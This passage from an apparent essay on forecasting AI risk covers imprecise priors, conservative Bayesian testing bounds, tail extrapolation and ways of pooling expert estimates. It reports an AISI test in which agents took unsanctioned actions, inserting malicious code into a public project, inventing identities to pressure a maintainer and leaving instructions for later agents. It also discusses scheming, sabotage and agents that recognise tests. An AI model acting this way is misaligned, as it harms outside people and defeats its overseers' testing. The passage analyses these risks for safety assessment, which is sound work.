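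The number s sets how quickly the forecaster learns. When n equals s, the real and imaginary runs have equal weight. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley recommended a value between 1 and 2. For two outcomes, s = 1 matches Jeffreys' prior and s = 2 matches Laplace's. With s = 2, the most pessimistic prior in the set initially gives misbehaviour a probability near 100%, which falls to 50% after two clean runs. A forecaster who suspects that the agent is waiting for a better opportunity would not change their mind that fast.

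Engineers have faced the same choice for equipment that rarely fails. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, use an example with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures. Thirty-five affected one component, one affected two, and none affected all four. With a uniform prior, the estimated share of failures that would disable all four is 2.5%. With another prior, which uses engineers' expected values but is otherwise meant to add little information, it is 0.1%. Troffaes and colleagues find this variation "somewhat alarming" and instead use a set of priors, with s anywhere from 1 to 10.

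The choice of s matters most when there are no events to count. These are the ranges after 1,000 clean runs.

| s | Event in the next run | At least one event in the next 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1% | 0 to 50% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.2% | 0 to 75% |
| 10 | 0 to 1% | 0 to 99.9% |

The 75% comes from the member with t at its upper limit of 1. For that member, the chance that the next 1,000 runs are all clean is

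(1000/1002) × (1001/1003) × … × (1999/2001) = (1000 × 1001)/(2000 × 2001) ≈ 25%

Even when the range is 0 to 0.2%, the chance of at least one event could still be three in four if deployment involves only as many runs as the test did. A developer who sees only the range may think the matter is nearly settled.

### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, gave AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

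With s = 2, these counts give a range of 10/124 to 12/124, or 8.1% to 9.7%, for the next run. The range is narrow, but the 122 runs involved seven different models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Range with s = 2 |
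|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20% to 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.7% to 8.1% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 to 4.3% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.1% to 9.7% |

The pooled range is far too low for Mythos 5 and too high for almost every other model. It also depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often and seen twice as many incidents, the pooled range would have been 11% to 13%, even though no model would have behaved differently.

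The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI writes that the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. Suppose four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent left behind. The rate for an agent working alone would then be closer to 5 in 43, which gives bounds of 11% and 16%. The model's formula has no term for dependence between runs, so the forecaster has to decide which runs to count before using it.

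### Deriving the worst-case prior

The imprecise Dirichlet model is for forecasters who can say almost nothing beforehand. An assessor of safety-critical software often knows a little more. For example, engineers may have built and carefully checked a separate access control that should stop an agent from altering its logs. The assessor might then justify 90% confidence that the agent tampers with its logs in at most 1 run in 10,000, but have no grounds for saying which rates below that bound are more likely, or how high the rate would be if it exceeded the bound.

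In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor finds the prior that gives his claim the least support after testing, among all the priors that fit his partial opinion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves a general theorem about this prior, and the simplest case takes only a few steps to prove.

Let the claim be that the tampering rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is x and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − x)ⁿ, so clean runs favour low rates over high ones. The assessor's 90% has to go on rates at or below 1 in 10,000, all of which satisfy the claim. It gains least from clean runs if it all sits at exactly 1 in 10,000. The other 10% has to go on rates above 1 in 10,000. Any part of it at or below 1 in 1,000 would also satisfy the claim, so the worst prior puts none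 there. Of the rates that violate the claim, the lowest survive clean runs best, so the whole 10% sits just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean runs, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The odds on the claim start at 9 to 1, and every clean run multiplies them by about 1.0009. After 1,000 clean runs the odds are about 22 to 1, and after 5,000 they are about 800 to 1.

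| Clean runs | Rate at most 1 in 1,000 | Rate at most 1 in 10,000 | Rate at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 90% | at least 90% | at least 0 |
| 1,000 | at least 95.7% | at least 90% | at least 0 |
| 5,000 | at least 99.9% | at least 90% | at least 0 |

Guaranteed confidence in the original bound of 1 in 10,000 never rises above 90%. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above it, too close for clean runs to separate them. For a bound of 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that the whole 90% lies at 1 in 10,000. As Zhao and colleagues note, no amount of testing will support a bound tighter than the one in the prior opinion.

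The worst-case prior allows only two values for the rate, which nobody believes. Salako and Muhammad explain that such a prior represents the most cautious reading of the assessor's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. They also distinguish this method from a robustness check, which covers both ends of the range. In the example, the best case is that the remaining 10% of the prior probability lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which makes the claim certain. The full range after 1,000 clean runs is therefore 95.7% to 100%. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system may need only the lower end, but a forecaster should report both.

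The method requires fewer clean runs when prior confidence is stronger. To reach 95% confidence in the 1 in 1,000 claim, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the tighter bound needs 830 clean runs, while one who starts with 50% needs 3,270 and one who starts with 10% needs 5,710. A board whose members disagree within that range could satisfy every member with 5,710 clean runs. The usual non-Bayesian test requires 2,995 clean runs regardless of prior beliefs, because a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing that many.

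### Self-driving cars and the 2025 extension

Zhao and colleagues developed their version for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had used the non-Bayesian test to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as those drivers. The conservative calculation requires 69 million miles if there is 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if there is 10%. The 90% might be reasonable if a simple safety system, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, can stop the car when its machine-learning parts fail.

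If the log-tampering assessor has only his 90% opinion, a single failure reduces his guaranteed confidence to zero, however many clean runs he also sees. His opinion allows the whole 90% to be on a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues assume that the fatality rate can't be lower than about one in a thousand trillion miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Even with this assumption, supporting a rate of 4.12 per billion miles after one fatality takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million by the non-Bayesian method.

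Salako and Muhammad's 2025 extension addresses a question developers are more likely to ask: will the next m runs all go well? The worst prior for this question is different. If the assessor holds the same 90% opinion and has seen 1,000 clean runs, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% at a failure rate of about 1 in 1,200. A much higher rate would probably have produced a failure already, and a much lower one would make future failures less likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs is then at most 12%, compared with 75% under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2. Most of that reduction comes from the one extra fact about the access control.

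The extension also allows for past failures, provided that the assessor can divide the possible failure rates into at least three ranges and give a probability to each. Salako and Muhammad use it to show how much the shape of an ordinary prior can affect the result unnoticed. They start with Laplace's uniform prior and keep only the probabilities it gives to three ranges: rates up to 1 in a million, rates from there to 1 in 10,000, and everything higher. An assessor who uses the full uniform prior needs 4,602 successes in a row to show with about 99% probability that the next 46 uses of a piece of software will succeed. With the worst prior that gives the three ranges the same probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861. Details of the uniform prior's shape that the assessor may be unable to defend therefore reduce the testing required by about nine-tenths.

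*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes deriving a partial prior from evidence about how developers built, trained and verified a network. An assessor might use this evidence to justify a limit on the average failure rate, or some probability that the system never fails. This is more promising for an image classifier, whose errors engineers can define, than for an open-ended agent. For an agent, the best support for a partial prior probably comes from simple controls around it, such as logs it can't write to. Conservative inference reduces the prior to one or two numbers that people can debate, but for scheming those numbers are as hard to justify as any other prior.

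### When more clean runs reduce confidence

The calculations so far treat runs as independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that if the assessor doubts this, a long record of successful runs can eventually lower the confidence he is entitled to.

To see why, suppose the assessor who puts 90% on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000 moves one percentage point of that 10% to a hypothesis on which all runs have the same outcome. Under this hypothesis, there is slightly more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that every run fails, and otherwise every run passes. A clean record of any length therefore has a probability of about 99.9%. If each run instead fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing 50,000 in a row is only 0.7%.

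| Clean runs | Confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | 38% |

Even after 50,000 clean runs, which would convince most people, the assessor can't conclude that the system fails much less than once in 10,000 runs, because his opinion gave no separate support to lower rates. Salako and Zhao show that the fall to zero doesn't happen if he can give some probability to the system having no faults. Otherwise he has to take seriously the less favourable explanations they mention, such as uniformly easy tests or undetected failures. Both are realistic in AI testing, where thousands of prompts may be variations on a few templates and another model often grades the answers.

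### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Deployment usually involves far more runs than testing. After 1,000 queries without a failure, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives a range of 0 to 99.99% for the chance of at least one failure in the next 100,000. To narrow that range, a forecaster needs either a stronger prior or more information from each query.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), at the AI developer Anthropic and elsewhere, tried the second approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so a query that it refuses in one test may still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by using the probability that the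 model assigns to a specific harmful answer.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect such a line for many distributions.

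In an invented example, the line implies that −log p halves each time queries become ten times rarer (using natural logarithms).

| How rare the query is | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably not produce the behaviour here, because even the worst query would produce it only about once in 3,000 attempts. But the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about once in seven attempts.

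Jones and colleagues tested forecasts like this on Claude models from 2024. In the main misuse experiment, they wrote queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

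The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-copying, where the probability of the bad answer varied with the instructions given to the model. The average error on these questions was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one.

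The study extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but a popular model handles billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the same line could extend that far, but nobody has checked it against real outcomes at that scale. The method also produces a single forecast rather than a range. Its assumption about the shape of the tail takes the place of a prior, and a forecaster could get a range by trying several plausible shapes.

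### Sets that are too wide to learn

Data cannot narrow the range of probabilities if a forecaster avoids all these assumptions by admitting every possible prior. This failure is called inertia. For example, if the set contains every prior probability of scheming strictly between 0 and 100%, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a prior of about 1 in 99,000 to only 1%. Every other final probability also follows from some prior in the set, so the range after the alarm is still 0 to 100%. Piatti and colleagues cite Walley's proof that this happens whatever the type or amount of data.

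The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids inertia because fixing s limits how much data it takes to shift any prior in the set. Piatti and colleagues show that avoiding inertia can depend on observing each run without error. Some priors in the set give nearly all their weight to the hypothesis that the agent misbehaves in every run. One clean run refutes that hypothesis if the auditor can be sure the run was clean. But if the monitor misses one offence in 1,000, a clean report still has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the hypothesis. However many clean reports the auditor collects, some prior in the set gave the hypothesis enough weight to leave it almost certain, so its upper probability stays at 100%.

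No real auditor detects everything, so the range of 0 to 0.2% after 1,000 clean runs strictly holds only if we ignore detection errors. Piatti and colleagues conclude that starting from near-ignorance may not be workable in real applications, and suggest looking for weak opinions that assume somewhat more. One example is 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, which limits how much weight any prior can put on higher rates, but the forecaster then has to defend that limit.

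### Information that widens the range

New evidence can also make a credal set less precise. The warning sign for scheming widened the range, but a reassuring result would have narrowed it. When every possible result would widen the range, statisticians call it dilation.

Suppose a laboratory has trained one of two models to sabotage its work, choosing which one by tossing a fair coin. A forecaster who knows them only as A and B gives a probability of exactly 50% to A being the saboteur. He then runs a detector that flags one of the two as the saboteur. As far as he knows, its accuracy could be as high as 90%, or as low as 30% if it responds to a feature more common in honest models. If the detector flags A, the probability that A is the saboteur equals the detector's accuracy, so it is between 30% and 90%. If it flags B, the probability that A is the saboteur is between 10% and 70%. The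 forecaster knew before running the detector that either result would replace his precise 50% with a wide range.

Critics of imprecise probability can fairly ask why a forecaster should look at free evidence that is certain to make his forecast vaguer. The best reply is that he doesn't know how accurate the detector is, so he could give a single figure only by guessing. He can reduce the problem by first testing the detector on models whose training he knows. If that narrows its accuracy to between 80% and 90%, an answer of A gives a forecast of 80% to 90%, which is more useful than the original 50%.

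### Deployment that differs from testing

All the bounds in this section assume that deployment resembles testing. AISI ran its tests with the developers' cyber-misuse filters off and with open internet access, and says these conditions do not reflect how the public accesses these models. It also says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, but people trying to misuse a model adapt to its defences.

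The system may also change. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars. They forecast the typical distance to the next takeover at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles by comparing several statistical models and correcting for the models' past errors. They warn against using such trends for rare, serious failures, because the latest software update might have made the car much more dangerous and the trend would not show this until something went wrong. AI developers also update their models often, and a record of clean runs applies only to the version that was tested.

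A forecaster can include some of this doubt in the range. Suppose an agent has passed 1,000 test runs, but 5% of its work in deployment will be unlike anything in the tests. For the familiar 95%, the chance of failure in a run is 0 to 0.2%. For the rest it could be 0 to 100%, so the overall range is 0 to 5.2%. A million more clean runs of the same kind would lower the upper end to 5.0%, but no number of them could lower it below 5%. If the agent can recognise tests, all of its work in deployment might be unfamiliar, and the range would then be 0 to 100% again.

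## Asking experts and combining their answers

When no test can narrow the range of reasonable estimates, as with an AI takeover, people often ask experts for a probability. It is impossible to tell from the number alone how much of it comes from the expert's prior and how much from evidence, so anyone combining several answers has to make assumptions about how the experts reached them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

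From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters to estimate risks to humanity, including those from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. Over four stages, the participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction, so they offered bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested the second idea on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters who tried to predict other people's forecasts were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

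This is weaker support for using the method on extinction. When a question has plenty of evidence, a forecaster can expect other people to get close to the truth, so predicting their answers is nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. On extinction, people could predict each other well and all be wrong. Someone who privately believes 10% but expects the others to say 2% scores best by predicting 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others also gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. Their skill at predicting others is only weak evidence that those lower probabilities are right.

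The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, but the two groups' answers overlapped a lot. A quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, while another quarter answered 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Scholars in other fields who work with their opponents on a joint study change their minds more often. About 34% of those surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. But those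 scholars could run an experiment together, which the tournament's participants could not do for extinction.

When priors are not unique, people can learn each other's probabilities, understand each other's arguments and still reasonably disagree. Under a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, rational people must have equal probabilities if they have identical priors and if their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this theorem and notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic.

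Other explanations are less flattering. Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement recalled slow feedback, hasty notes and mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts who took part had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These experts were an unusual group, so the tournament can't show what AI experts in general believe.

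The form of the question may also affect the estimates. When the Institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because many experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of about 1,000, far more than the eightfold gap between the two medians.

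The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so short-term accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group.

### What the concerned and the sceptical disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives 25% and 0.1% for the same study, a 250-fold gap. Lohn sometimes calls the event extinction, but existential catastrophe is broader,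 so these figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that both groups thought powerful AI highly likely. By Lohn's account, the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. These disagreements are largely about priors, because they concern which past cases to use and how far to trust a chain of reasoning. They are also partly about timing, because someone who expects slow change can give a low risk estimate for 2100 without believing that AI will be safe in the long run.

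The Institute's more recent panel also suggests that the main dispute isn't about when the technology will arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, though these dates don't indicate whether people will control it.

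A forecaster learns more by asking experts what would change their minds than by asking for another probability. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would substantially change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their estimates. By their estimates, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffectual response, but it supplied only 6.3% of the maximum possible information.

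The concerned experts, whose average forecast was 17%, cared more about whether developers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. An announcement that AI had passed strict alignment tests might therefore lower their forecasts but barely change the superforecasters'. The samples were small, and every expert was worried while every superforecaster was fairly sceptical, so the study can't show whether occupation or existing opinion caused the difference.

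Disagreements can also come from definitions or values. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the participants' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An interviewer could sort experts' premises the same way before combining their numbers. If two experts mean different things by "catastrophe", the average of their answers does not estimate the probability of either event.

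### Averages and geometric means

Suppose the calm forecaster's 1% and the worried forecaster's 25% are probabilities of the same event, and a company wants a single number. Their average is 13%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 5%. A company that would stop a project at 10% would stop if it used the average but not if it used the geometric mean.

The average is right if one of the two forecasters has the correct account and nobody has any idea which. The geometric mean suits forecasters who have read the same evidence and misjudged it by similar factors in opposite directions. If their answers are 1% and 25%, the geometric mean is 5%, which is five times the lower answer and a fifth of the higher one. If the forecasters started with the same prior and then learned different, independent facts, neither method is right, and the combined odds are the product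 of their odds divided by their prior odds.

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Average | 13% |
| Geometric mean | 5% |
| Independent evidence, both started at 50% | 0.3% |
| Independent evidence, both started at 5% | 6% |
| Independent evidence, both started at 1% | 25% |

In the last row, only the worried forecaster has learned anything, so all the evidence is theirs. In the row that starts from 50%, both forecasters have found strong evidence against the hypothesis, and their combined evidence is even stronger.

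As with Freitas-Groff's reference classes, an average depends mostly on the high answers and a geometric mean on the low ones. If the calm forecaster said one in a million instead of 1%, the average would fall only to 12.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, and a few of the tournament's participants did answer zero for extinction from AI. The median avoids both problems but discards most of the answers. The quartiles imply that the AI experts' average was at least 3.8%, compared with their median of 3%.

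Averaging probabilities also gives different results depending on whether it is done before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the company learns something ten times as probable if the system is scheming as if it is not. Averaging the two forecasts and then updating gives a 60% probability of scheming, while updating each forecast first and then averaging gives 43%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, known as logarithmic pooling, gives 37% in either order.

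Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Lohn describes it in terms of the order in which an analyst combines experts, and says that averaging lacks it. But equal-weight averaging passes his own test. If A and B each combine with C before combining with each other, A and B each get a quarter of the weight and C gets half, just as they do if A and B combine first. Averaging differs from methods that have the property when the experts update on new evidence.

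### What a distribution adds and what it hides

The company could avoid a single number by giving half its weight to 1% and half to 25%. For one system, the probability of scheming is still 13%. But if the company trains ten similar systems and thinks that one of the two rates applies to all of them, the chance that at least one is scheming is 52%, compared with 75% if each had an independent 13% chance.

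The distribution also makes the half-and-half weights look as if they were based on knowledge. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* reports the view that simply combining the beliefs of a panel that disagrees can overstate precision, and that credal sets, which need no weights, suit such cases better. Lohn also objects that distributions impose a structure, such as a bell curve, that analysts can rarely justify.

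Readers can also easily mistake agreement among experts for knowledge. One reader of the tournament announcement thought the 95% intervals around the median extinction forecasts looked narrow. Another explained that the intervals measure uncertainty about what the median forecaster would say, not each forecaster's own uncertainty. Quadrupling the number of participants would roughly halve the width of the intervals, even if nobody learned more about AI.

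### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn wants analysts to ask experts how probable a catastrophe is, and also how strong the evidence is for and against it. His example is a six-sided die with one face that has a star, two that are blank, and three that nobody has seen. The *Belief* in a star on the next roll is 1/6, or 17%, because one face definitely has a star. The *Plausibility* is 4/6, or 67%, because four faces have or could have one. Someone who had to state a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

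These terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet (C, N, I), where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and Plausibility is C + I, which equals 1 − N. For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6).

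The triplet can distinguish between experts who give the same number for different reasons. An expert who says 25% might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), in which case she knows all she needs to and thinks a catastrophe is improbable. If she means (0.25, 0, 0.75), she has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. A government would reasonably be more worried by the second answer, since an expert who gives it considers a catastrophe entirely plausible.

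### Combining experts by Dempster's and Yager's rules

Lohn introduces the problem of combining evidence with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. The chance that only Mrs Peacock is reliable is 80% × 25%, or 20%. The chance that only Miss Scarlett is reliable is 15%, and the chance that neither is reliable is 5%. The remaining 60% goes to the case in which both are reliable, which is impossible if there was only one killer.

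Dempster's rule discards that 60% and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief of 50% that Mustard did it and 37.5% that Plum did, and leaves 12.5% as ignorance. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, so the Beliefs stay at 20% and 15% and the other 65% is ignorance.

Lohn gives an AI example with two invented experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The result depends mostly on what they mean by the other 85% and 80%. If these are their confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule divides 0.03 by the total weight of agreement, 0.71, and gets 4.2%, while Yager's rule leaves Belief at 3% and adds the conflict to Plausibility.

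If the experts mean that they are ignorant about the remaining weight, their opinions don't conflict. Evidence of catastrophe is absent only if neither expert supplies any, which has weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so Belief in catastrophe is 32%. Lohn also considers an analyst who regards each expert as 30% reliable and moves 70% of each opinion to ignorance.

| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
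|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

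Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence, and Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles. Most AI experts are closer to the second case. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Dempster's rule would treat such experts as independent. If ten experts each have 15% certainty of catastrophe and leave the other 85% uncommitted, the rule gives a combined Belief of 80%, even if all ten got their 15% from the same paper.

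The 4.2% also depends on a hidden prior. When neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule for two people who both started at 50%. If the experts had started at 5%, and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be 46%. An analyst who doesn't ask what the experts' priors were could therefore be wrong by a factor of about eleven.

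### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn converts triplets into probabilities with the formula p = C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. For the die it gives 1/3, which assumes that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. The auditor with unreadable logs made the same kind of assumption when he supposed that the missing runs resembled the others. The assumption is tolerable when three of six faces are hidden, but Lohn also applies the formula to the triplet (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) and gets 25%. An expert who claims to know almost nothing then appears to have a fairly definite opinion. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would instead give about 50%.

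| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|
| The die: (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | 33% | 42% |
| Almost complete ignorance: (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 25% | 50% |
| Possible sceptic: (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Possible concerned expert: (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) | 25% | 50% |

Lohn explains in a footnote that ignorance acts as a 50% prior. But combining an explicit 50% prior with the second triplet by Dempster's rule gives just under 50%. The same triplet would leave the calm forecaster at 1% and the worried one at 25%. These results are more sensible for such weak evidence than the formula's drop from 50% to 25%, which requires using 0.001 against 0.003 as a likelihood ratio of one third, however small both numbers are.

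The last two rows come from Lohn's suggestion that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe despite a 250-fold gap in their probabilities, and disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. This depends on his formula, since splitting the ignorance equally reduces the gap to a factor of two. Lohn presents the suggestion only as a mathematical possibility. He thinks the groups' actual arguments imply different levels of Belief, because the concerned group gives more weight to evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics give more to evidence against it.

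### Pearl's criticism and the limits of the brief

Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set, and cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory. Suppose the two experts in Lohn's example mean that the probability of catastrophe is at least 15% and at least 20%. A probability of 20% is consistent with both statements, but the combined Belief is 32%, and treating that as a lower bound would rule out 20%. The higher figure makes sense only if each expert has separate evidence for a catastrophe, and we can't tell whether they do from their lower bounds alone.

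Lohn also cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh on the paradoxical results that Dempster's rule can produce. Suppose one investigator of an AI incident gives a 99% probability that an agent was scheming and 1% that a software bug was responsible. Another gives 99% to an outsider having hijacked the agent and also gives 1% to a bug. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they conflict, which makes a bug certain. Yager's rule gives almost complete ignorance, which better describes the state of the investigation.

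Lohn accepts that having several rules with strange and varied results is an "important shortcoming". He also says policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' opinions about the strength of evidence as of their probabilities. Experts' probabilities may be more accurate because experts have had more practice with them, but he thinks it could sometimes be easier to judge an expert's reliability than the claim itself. His main reason for the change is to help people describe and communicate risk better, rather than to improve accuracy. Pearl, whom Lohn quotes, agrees that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

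The objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also applies to triplets. A sceptic who asks why he should accept an expert's estimate of 25% can ask the same about her triplet of 0.25, 0 and 0.75. The triplet at least prompts him to ask separately about the evidence on each side, so those two extra questions are easier to defend than the arithmetic that combines the answers.

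Some of the forecasters behind the tournament and its follow-up now seem interested in the approach. Lohn reports that a 2025 article by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Belief Updating in AI-risk Debates*, calls for giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including the techniques he describes. But he knows of no study that has used Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. Researchers could repeat the follow-up, ask both groups for triplets, and then check, after a dated event such as a major AI incident, whether the people who had claimed the most ignorance changed their probabilities the most.

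## Comparing and scoring the forecasts

Once a dated question resolves, people can check each forecast against what happened and build a track record for each forecaster. These track records might show whose prior to trust on questions nobody can check, if skill on one kind of question carries over to the other.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

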